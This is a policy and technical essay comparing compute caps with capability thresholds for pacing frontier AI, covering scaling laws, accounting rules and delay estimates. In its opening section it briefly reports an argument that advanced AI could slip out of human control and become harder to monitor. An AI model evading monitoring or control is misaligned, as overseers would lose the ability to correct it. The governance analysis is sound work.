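The heads of two leading AI companies published plans on 30 November 2026 that would mainly limit what models can do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes five elements for a US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Amodei lists a limit on capabilities compute as one legal option, but he prefers to bar models that exceed set capability thresholds without matching safeguards. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

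Under a rule of this kind, a developer could continue at full speed if its safeguards were ready, but would otherwise have to wait. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the developer would assess the risks before each new training run, before using the model internally and before selling it. A regulator could forbid the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

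Anthropic has also postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January, or later if its security work is not advanced enough. According to UA.News, it has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, monitoring and compliance, and is moving more than a hundred other employees. Smaller experiments continue. These facts do not show what share of Anthropic's compute still goes to capabilities research, which Dean and Larsen's disclosures would show.

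OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day and written by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. They argue that even a system that shared its makers' aims perfectly could slip out of human control. Society could raise the limits as confidence in safety measures grew and people's own abilities improved. To move past each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

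A limit on intelligence needs a way to measure it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ and thinks that perplexity, together with other tests, offers the most promising basis for thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a test passage, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

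perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p)

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model's predictions are about as good as a random guess among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

A perplexity threshold would work much like a ceiling on training compute. When developers use the same methods, perplexity falls quite predictably as training compute rises, and they can forecast it for a large run from several small ones. Unlike a fixed compute ceiling, the threshold would tighten automatically as methods improved, because developers would reach it with fewer FLOP. Comparisons between companies would need the same test text and a common unit, since models divide text into tokens differently. Perplexity would also miss some progress, because reinforcement learning can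 make a model much better at mathematics or programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text. This gives OpenAI a good reason to want other tests as well.

### The case for limiting compute

The main advantage of compute is still that an authority can count it before a model exists. By the time a model fails a capability test, its developer already has the weights, which a thief might copy and the developer's own staff might use. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can feasibly measure compute, for example by operations per second, memory and the connections between machines, and that only a few companies have enough of it to matter. It also says that inspectors could verify the amount and allocation of compute now or in the near future.

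Measuring a company's compute split also takes less judgement than applying a capability threshold. An authority that sets capability thresholds has to decide which abilities are dangerous, how to test for them and which safeguards are sufficient, and the company usually knows more than the authority about all three. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports the first three of Amodei's principles but doubts that they would have enough force. He does not see how a law could specify a risk report that is hard to game, and he complains that outside evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that the companies promised. His criticism applies equally to a capability threshold, which is only as strict as the evidence required to pass it. It also applies in part to a compute cap, because separating capabilities research from safety research takes judgement. But even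 if that line is badly drawn, an auditor can still compare the number of chip-hours with the size of the data centre.

Compute accounts may also be necessary under a capability rule, because a developer required to use particular safeguards could apply them only to the models it declares. For this reason, Larsen and Dean argue that nearly every approach to pacing would benefit from a verified account of the company's compute. OpenAI's experience shows why companies have a motive to provide one. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at what it called a "real competitive cost", and it says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

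### The case for limiting capability

A capability threshold applies to something closer to the harm than compute is. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) point out that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much damage as a large general one, and that compute-based rules become outdated as developers get more from each FLOP. They criticize laws that use training compute to identify risky models, and would rather regulate by how people use a system and what data went into it. Their point about efficiency also applies to a 15% cap. If better methods doubled what a company got from each chip-hour, the cap would allow twice as much effective research on the same machines, while a threshold for dangerous abilities would stay the same.

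A flat cap also slows both careful and careless developers. A company that found a reliable way to control its models would still have only 15% of its compute for improving them. Under a capability threshold, the same discovery would let it move ahead of its rivals, giving it a commercial reason to invest in safeguards. A regulator could tie the cap to compliance, as the threshold in effect is, by allowing a larger share to companies that met stated conditions.

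Lifland and colleagues take the idea further in their August list of domestic measures. The list has four options:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, which a regulator could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute for customers
- the minimum shares for customers and public safety research
- a limit on how capable the models used for AI research may be
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would judge

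They recommend starting with the simplest rule and moving to the more demanding ones, using only one of the middle two. They think the risk limit would be the best rule if a government could apply it well, because a developer could then choose the cheapest way to be safe, including less efficient but safer methods. They also warn that risk assessment is subjective, which gives a malicious or incompetent government more room to apply the rule badly. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month for each company, which would add up to about 11% over twelve months for a single company. Applying this limit would depend heavily on judgement, because nobody has a method that can reliably distinguish a 1% risk from 2% or 0.1%.

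### Using both

Several proposals combine the two kinds of limit. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure the capabilities of the leading models and adjust the minimum compute shares accordingly. It would use a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests to make the score harder to game. Companies would comply by reallocating compute.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a similar plan, but its measures would be conditional. An authority would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. Once a developer crossed one of those thresholds, the government would give companies incentives to move compute and staff to other work. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the institute, describes that other work as research that makes further automation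 safer, or as the wider use of existing AI. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, and they prefer policies that would do little harm if the danger never appeared. A permanent 15% cap would not meet that standard, because it would burden companies from the first day. The conditional plan would burden them less before a threshold was crossed, but it relies on someone noticing the crossing in time.

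In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) of the AI Futures Project compare the cap with rules that keep new models out of AI research for a waiting period. They rate the cap as about equally good or slightly better, and consider the difference small enough that political feasibility should decide between the two. Ideally they would use both, because the cap takes effect at once while the waiting period has more lasting benefits. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* groups limits on compute with limits on the use of AI in research, and considers this group the most representative form of pacing in a debate that includes work by Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought.

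Companies that want to adopt any of these limits together before a law requires them face an antitrust obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint promise to slow down as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, may forbid. An existing statute on joint research gives only partial protection, so the firm stresses the need for government involvement and possibly a new exemption from Congress. A developer that published its own compute split, or capped its own research without consulting its rivals, would run much less risk. Developers that agreed on 15%, or on a common perplexity limit, would probably need the government's approval first.

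## How a ceiling changes model size

Under any kind of limit, a developer has a limited number of operations for training its next model and must divide them between a bigger model and more training data. With the best split, model size grows much more slowly than compute, so a lower ceiling reduces model size by a smaller percentage than it reduces compute.

### The best size for a given number of operations

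Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, as in the estimate for DeepSeek-V3. Two produce the output: the computer multiplies an input by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum. The other four work out how the parameter contributed to the error and pass the error back to earlier layers. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data, the total C is

C ≈ 6ND

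Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train 10 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, or a trillion parameters on 170 billion tokens. The most accurate model lies somewhere between. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for it by training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They describe a model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, as

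L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as the data grows. With 6ND fixed, doubling N means halving D, and the model size with the lowest loss grows as C to the power β/(α + β). Three ways of fitting the experiments gave values between 0.46 and 0.50 for this power, so the best N and the best D both grow roughly as the square root of compute, and their ratio stays at about 20 tokens per parameter.

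Hoffmann and colleagues tested the result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60%.

Setting D = 20N gives C = 120N², and so

N = √(C / 120)

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Best number of parameters | Training tokens |
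|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| 10²⁵ | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion |
| 10²⁶ | 910 billion | 18 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion |

Lowering the ceiling tenfold divides the best model size by √10, or about 3.2, and the amount of training data by the same factor. The highest proposed ceiling is a thousand times the lowest, so the best model size under it is about 32 times as large. These figures depend on the experiments' results, which differ from earlier findings. A scaling law from 2020 implied that a tenfold change in compute should change model size by a factor of 5.5.

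The lower rows of the table are extrapolations. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large runs, and they saw signs that their formula might overestimate the best model size at high compute. But the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up fairly well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a finding that better data lowers the ratio. At 10 tokens per parameter, the best size under a 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling would be about 130 billion parameters, and a tenfold cut in the ceiling would still divide that size by 3.2.

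### Parameters that the count leaves out

The table assumes the model uses every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 use only some of them for each token, so N in the formula is the number of active parameters, as Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) explain in *Parameters vs FLOPs*. The inactive parameters increase the model's size without adding to the FLOP count.

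Several developers publish enough data to calculate this. The figures below come from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), by the company Arcee AI and its partners, *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and *DeepSeek-V4*. The FLOP estimates use 6 × active parameters × tokens and cover only pre-training. The last column applies the square-root rule to the same compute.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Best size without experts |
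|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 22 billion |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 105 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 144 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 157 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 284 billion |

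DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than five times as many parameters as the rule gives, but uses only about a sixth of that number to process each token. Kimi K2 is three and a half times the size of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although its pre-training took only about a fifth more compute. An authority therefore could not work out a model's size from the FLOP count of its training run.

Very large models can fit under a fairly low ceiling. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, as Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Under a 10²⁵ ceiling, a developer could train a model with these parameter counts on 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Kimi K2 received. That model would have nearly ten times as many parameters as the first table gives for that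 ceiling.

A FLOP ceiling encourages developers to build models with more inactive parameters. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models, which use a smaller share of their parameters for each token, reached a lower loss at a fixed amount of compute. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, found that the loss kept falling up to the sparsest models in their range, which use 1.5% of their parameters for each token. They therefore found no best total size when only the number of operations was limited.

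Hardware limited the model's total size, because all the parameters need memory and sending tokens to many experts takes time during which chips do less arithmetic. Sarkar and colleagues calculated that a model with more than 96% of its parameters idle could not complete the planned training in five days on four servers. Limits on memory or interconnect bandwidth may therefore restrict total size more than a FLOP ceiling does. Their scaling law is based on models of up to 79 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but they also checked the method's choices on models of up to 250 billion.

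When Abnar and colleagues compared models with the same pre-training loss, the sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension, possibly because they do less computation per token. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first helped the sparser ones more. A developer could therefore recover some of the lost performance by letting a sparse model compute for longer when answering, which a ceiling on training does not restrict.

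### Small models trained on extra data

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the most accurate model for a given amount of training compute, but it does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Gopher and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had only one or two tokens per parameter. Developers now often use far more than 20 because a smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it. Trinity Nano is an extreme case, with about 1,700 training tokens for each of its 6 billion parameters and 10,000 for each active one.

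*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes this choice in the scaling law. It assumes that one budget covers both training and use, and that the finished model makes several attempts at each question. A smaller model can make more attempts within the same budget. Across eight tasks, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on much more data than the rule of 20 suggests. The researchers trained some of these models and found them substantially stronger than the conventional choice, even after post-training.

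A developer training a 30-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens would need 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, it could keep the model the same size and cut the data to 5.6 trillion tokens, which is still 185 tokens per parameter. The model would lose some accuracy but remain cheap to run. For models like this, developers would probably respond to a ceiling by cutting training data before model size.

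A ceiling on training compute might even make some models larger. Training a smaller model on extra data uses more compute during training, which the ceiling limits, to save compute when the model is run, which it does not limit. A developer at the ceiling who wanted the most capable model would therefore have reason to train a larger model on less data, moving back towards 20 tokens per parameter, and accept that it would take more compute to run.

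### Reinforcement learning and generated data

The formula C = 6ND covers one pass of training over existing text, but developers now spend much of their compute on other stages. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) says reinforcement learning uses the most compute of any post-training method. It cites OpenAI's statement that it increased this training about tenfold for o3, its 2025 reasoning model.

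Each token the model generates in reinforcement learning costs more than a token of pre-training data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts three steps. The model writes its attempts, which takes 2N operations per token. A reference copy of the model then processes the same tokens, for another 2N, so that the training can keep the new model from drifting too far from the old one. Updating the parameters takes the usual 6N, which brings the total to

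C ≈ 10 × N × number of generated tokens

If a developer uses half its allowance this way, the best model size for pre-training falls by a factor of √2. Under a 10²⁴ ceiling, it would drop from 91 billion to about 65 billion parameters.

The effect of a ceiling can depend heavily on how it defines training. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains a small model to suggest ideas to a second model, which does not change. To score eight sets of suggestions for one problem, the second model writes 1,024 answers and a judge assesses each one. A typical training step took 413 seconds. Answering and judging took about 94% of that time, and updating the parameters took about 10 seconds. Time is an imperfect measure of operations, since chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it, but a rule that counted only the updates would still miss most of the work. MIRI's draft treaty counts processes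 that adjust a model's parameters, so it would need to specify whether that includes generating the answers.

Generated data raises the same problem earlier in development. To train *Kimi K2*, Moonshot AI generated a large number of examples of models using tools. The chips that generate such examples are running a finished model, even though the purpose is to train another one.

### What counts towards the total

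*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers count all the compute they use in developing the final system. The principles are meant for legal thresholds that trigger duties, but a ceiling would need similar rules.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on them. A developer under a 10²⁵ ceiling trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, after abandoning an earlier attempt 40% of the way through. It generated 2 trillion of those tokens with an older 300-billion-parameter model, which it had trained on 20 trillion tokens. It then uses a trillion generated tokens for reinforcement learning on the new model.

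| Work added to the count | Calculation | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training | 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 × 100 billion × 1 trillion | 7.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing the generated data | 2 × 300 billion × 2 trillion | 8.2 × 10²⁴ |
| The abandoned run | 40% of the final pre-training | 1.06 × 10²⁵ |
| Training the older model | 6 × 300 billion × 20 trillion | 4.66 × 10²⁵ |

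The developer has used 60% of its allowance by the narrowest count and nearly five times its allowance by the widest. The choice of count matters almost as much as the choice between ceilings of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵.

Distillation accounts for most of the difference. Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to train the older model. They report that 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves it out, while the European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines include it. Their example of the resulting loophole is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted cost of about $6 million excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, from which it partly learned. The problem is harder with DeepSeek-V4, for which the company trained separate specialist models for different fields, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into a single model. A count that covered only the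 last stage would leave out the compute used to train all the specialists.

Proposals differ on whether **discarded runs** should count toward the ceiling. Aguirre would not count trial models that people examined and rejected, whereas Casper and colleagues think that leaving out discarded branches would make the count easy to manipulate. A developer could train five models, keep the best and report one-fifth of the compute. But if a ceiling counted every failed run, a technical fault could stop an honest developer from finishing its model, which would not happen under a reporting threshold.

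**Repeated work** creates a smaller gap. To save memory, developers often delete intermediate results and calculate them again when needed. Repeating all the calculations that produce the output would raise the total from 6ND to 8ND. Sarkar and colleagues leave this out of their measure of useful training, but a meter on the chip would include it. DeepSeek repeats only the calculations that take less compute, but it also had to rewind training slightly when the loss suddenly jumped. An authority that compared a developer's 6ND estimate with meter readings would need to allow for both recalculation and rewinding.

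**Open models** need different treatment under a ceiling. Casper and colleagues would exempt freely available models and data, because everyone can already use them and records of how they were made are often poor. They suggest that the exemption should not cover anything the developer itself released in roughly the previous six months. Under this exemption, a developer could download Kimi K3 and continue training it with a full allowance. The lower limit on post-training in MIRI's draft is one way to restrict this. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold for further work on a model the bill already covered.

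**Safety work** is exempt in this proposal if it only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that others could audit. A ceiling strengthens the case for an exemption, because without one, every operation spent on safety would leave one fewer for making the model more capable. A ceiling also increases the temptation to relabel ordinary research as safety work.

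Casper and colleagues also want a separate threshold for money spent. Models can write training text cheaply, but they use many FLOP to do it. With a ceiling on compute alone, a rich developer could hire thousands of experts to write better training data, which is expensive but takes no FLOP, and get a more capable model for the same number of operations.

### Operations, parameters and capability

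A ceiling directly limits only the operations that the rules count. For pre-training, the ceiling limits the product of active parameters and tokens, so a developer can increase one by reducing the other. The ceiling does not determine the total number of parameters in a mixture-of-experts model.

A direct limit on parameters would be easier to evade than a compute ceiling, since a developer could train a small model for longer. It would also be harder to check. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that a cloud provider can verify compute without seeing the model's design.

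A compute ceiling is even more loosely connected to capability than to size. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with only 23 billion active parameters out of 375 billion that ranks first or second among open-weight models on most of its tests of programming and independent work, though it lags in advanced science. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that, in DeepSeek's own tests, a base model with at most 16 billion active parameters matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion. The company attributes part of the gain to better training data. Because methods change quickly, Casper and colleagues recommend that regulators revise the thresholds and counting rules regularly, for example every three or six months.

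## How a ceiling changes training time and the pace of progress

Limiting a cluster's speed makes a training run longer, while limiting the run's total FLOP makes it shorter. How soon developers reach a given level of ability depends instead on how fast their compute would otherwise have grown and how much of the lost compute better methods can make up for.

### The length of one run

Rearranging the formula for the size of a run gives its duration:

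time = C / (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

C is the total FLOP, and utilisation is the fraction of their rated speed that the chips achieve. Under the November 2026 rule, Chinese companies may use roughly 760 H100s at one foreign data centre before its supplier needs a licence. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 2.6 × 10²² FLOP a day. In 90 days they would complete about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat less than DeepSeek-V3's training took. The table compares this cluster with one of 100,000 H100s at the same utilisation.

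| Size of run (FLOP) | 760 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 38 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 13 months | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | more than 10 years | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | more than 100 years | nearly 10 months |

These times are for 16-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit arithmetic could cut them by up to half.

A ceiling on total FLOP shortens each training run, as the right-hand column shows. A company with 100,000 H100s that had to stop at 10²⁵ FLOP would finish a run in three days and could do about 120 such runs a year. Shorter runs would leave it far more compute for experiments.

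Under a limit on speed, a developer could in theory reach any total by training for long enough, but methods improve during the run. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date, has a cluster of fixed size, and must choose its methods when the run begins. A longer run must start earlier, with worse methods. If methods make each FLOP g times as productive every year, the best length for the run is 1/ln g years. For a threefold yearly gain, that is about 11 months, in which 760 H100s would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running them for longer would produce a worse model than waiting and starting with newer methods. If the cluster could also grow fivefold a year, the best length would fall to a little over four months.

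Developers can change some methods partway through a training run, which makes somewhat longer runs worthwhile. But a mistake that nobody notices for months can waste all the work that followed it, and developers earn nothing from a model while it is still in training.

### How long a cut in compute delays progress

For the whole field, the delay depends on growth. If a developer's compute grows g-fold each year and a limit divides it by r, the developer reaches any given amount of compute later by

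delay in years = ln r / ln g

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that training compute at the leading companies grows about fivefold a year. The proposed cap would cut capabilities research from 64% of a company's compute, the share in the example disclosure, to 15%. At that growth rate, this 4.3-fold cut would delay training compute by about 11 months (ln 4.3 / ln 5 ≈ 0.9 years). This calculation assumes that training falls in proportion to the rest of capabilities research and that the company's compute keeps growing as before, and it leaves out any change in methods.

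If growth were slower, the same cut would cause a longer delay. The delay would be 1.3 years at threefold growth a year and 2.1 years at twofold growth. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because larger data centres take longer to plan and build. Its projection adds a year of lead time for every tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute. It thinks companies may keep up fivefold growth in training compute for another year or two by moving compute from other uses. A company at its 15% cap could do this only by giving up experiments.

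The 11-month figure is close to Dean and Larsen's estimate that the cap would cause a one-year delay to an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. Their estimate presumably comes from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which Lifland and colleagues used to assess their own plan. In that model, a system's ability depends on its training compute and the efficiency of its software. Human and AI researchers use experiments to improve the software, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A cap on capabilities compute therefore leaves less for final training runs, experiments and AI researchers.

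The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If the same relationship holds for smaller changes and for cuts, a 4.3-fold cut in compute would slow progress by a factor of about 2.8. Progress that takes seven months at full speed would then take 19 months, a delay of one year.

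So the two estimates agree partly by luck, since one concerns an amount of compute and the other the speed of research. If methods kept improving threefold a year despite the cap, a company's effective compute, meaning its FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, would grow fifteenfold a year. The same cut would then delay the company by only ln 4.3 / ln 15 years, or a little over six months. The delay would reach a full year only if the cap also slowed research into methods.

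Lifland and colleagues warn that a constant share would delay progress mostly while models are still relatively weak. They would prefer the delay to come late in an intelligence explosion, when the danger is greater and the models could help with safety research. A rule that kept recently trained models out of AI research would put more of the delay in that later period, with faster progress at first.

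A company can also delay a run without any limit on compute. Anthropic has postponed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. By the delay formula, cutting compute by about 17% would cause the same delay. But Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, so the January run can use any better methods they produce. At a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, six weeks would make each FLOP in that run about 14% more productive. Anthropic will also test a 14-day wait before it uses a new advanced model to improve later ones, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

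### A limited share and a fixed limit

A limit on the share of compute causes a one-time setback, after which growth resumes, while a fixed limit causes a widening gap between the compute a company can use and what it would otherwise have used. The table assumes that compute for capabilities research would otherwise grow fivefold a year and that the fixed limit equals the company's starting level.

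| Years after the limit begins | No limit | Share cut from 64% to 15% | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 25 | 5.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 125 | 29 | 1 |

The company with the share limit loses more at first. It returns to its starting level after about 11 months, and from then on it stays about 11 months behind where it would have been. The company under the fixed limit loses nothing on the first day, but its compute falls behind by another factor of five every year. If methods improved threefold a year for everyone, its effective compute would fall about seven months further behind an unrestricted rival's each year.

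A company can make up some of the delay once a limit ends. Under a share limit, it still owns all its chips, so it could move those serving customers back to research almost immediately, increasing its research compute more than fourfold.

Forethought describes a much larger version of this problem in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. The deal would pause software progress from about 2030 but let both countries keep building data centres. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Assuming each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and a day or less if it broke down in 2040. Limiting the total number of chips would prevent this build-up, but it would also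 remove compute that Plan A's designers want for making AI safer.

### Better methods under a fixed limit

With compute fixed, a developer can still improve its models by getting more out of each FLOP. If methods make each FLOP m times as productive every year, a developer with an r-fold shortfall in compute makes it up in

ln r / ln m years

A developer with a tenth of the compute it needs would wait 2.1 years if training efficiency tripled each year, and 1.3 years if it rose sixfold each year. To stop the best permitted model from improving, an authority would have to lower the ceiling at the same rate.

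Researchers disagree widely about the rate. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, uses a factor of about three a year, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead derives a factor of about 3.5 from time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. Within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The slope was about the same in both families, which let the researchers separate the effect of extra compute from the effect of better methods.

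*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to observe directly how fast the training compute needed for a given ability falls. It took a leading model, found later models of similar ability that used less training compute, and kept only those that set a new low. Where at least three models qualified, it fitted a line to estimate the rate. The estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. The paper calls this method quite unreliable because there was so little data. In one of its examples, GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute.

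| Gain per year | Where the figure comes from | Time to make up a tenfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | lowest direct estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.3 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, cited by Barnett | 2.1 years |
| 3.5× | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 1.8 years |
| 6× | illustration | 1.3 years |
| 10× | median direct estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1 year |
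| 400× | highest direct estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | less than 5 months |

An authority that fixed a limit for three years could therefore be planning for a 27-fold gain or, at the median direct estimate, a 1,000-fold gain.

All these rates come from years in which developers' compute was growing fast, and they may not hold under a ceiling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured the effect of individual innovations and found that some save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Two of these account for 88% of the gain between 2017 and 2023 on a logarithmic scale, an estimate that relies partly on extrapolation. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was the better balance of model size and training data that Hoffmann and colleagues found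 with Chinchilla. The paper suggests that growth in compute may explain much of the progress that earlier studies attributed to the passage of time.

If that is right, a developer held at a fixed amount of compute would keep its existing savings but lose the further savings that come from applying the same methods in larger runs. It would therefore need longer to make up a shortfall than the table indicates.

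### Compute for experiments

Researchers have to test new methods, and testing takes compute. A ceiling might therefore slow the improvements that would otherwise weaken it.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, examined how much compute past discoveries had needed. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. He then used the original papers to estimate the total FLOP of each innovation's published experiments and the combined speed of the hardware, and counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps.

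About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible under a very tight cap, whether it limited each one to the FLOP used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or to the speed of eight H100s. The transformer took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips. Nine of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a full model. Some of these nine still needed many chips at once. The published work on ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across chips, used hardware rated at 50,000 trillion FLOP/s, equivalent to about 50 H100s.

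Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow the improvement of methods dramatically. He also doubts that American export controls have this effect on rival states, which already have enough hardware for such research. His count of the compute used in research has several weaknesses, most of which he lists himself. It leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training, and everything that companies keep secret, so the research used more compute than he counted. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have designed experiments that needed less of it.

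The count also gives every innovation equal weight. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the gains come from two innovations, the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling rule. The transformer would have fit easily under the cap, but the study that produced the scaling rule would not. Training Chinchilla alone took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, hundreds of times as much as GPT-2. Hoffmann and colleagues might have found the same rule with less compute. Even so, half the innovations could easily account for much less than half the progress.

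Experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow research. MIRI's draft treaty would limit a training run to the same 10²⁴ FLOP.

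### Replacing compute with researchers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether more researchers, human or artificial, could make up for less compute. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. If σ is above 1, a laboratory can largely replace experiments with careful thought. If it is below 1, extra researchers soon run out of compute to test their ideas.

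Suppose compute and labour carry equal weight in research, and a company cuts its research compute from 64% to 15% of its total.

- With σ = 2, research would slow to 55% of its former speed, and 2.3 times as many researchers would restore it.
- With σ = 0.5, research would slow to 38%, and no number of researchers could bring it above 47%.

AI systems that do research also run on chips, and a cap on capabilities compute would count the compute they use. Extra research labour would have to come from people or from models that needed less compute to do the same work.

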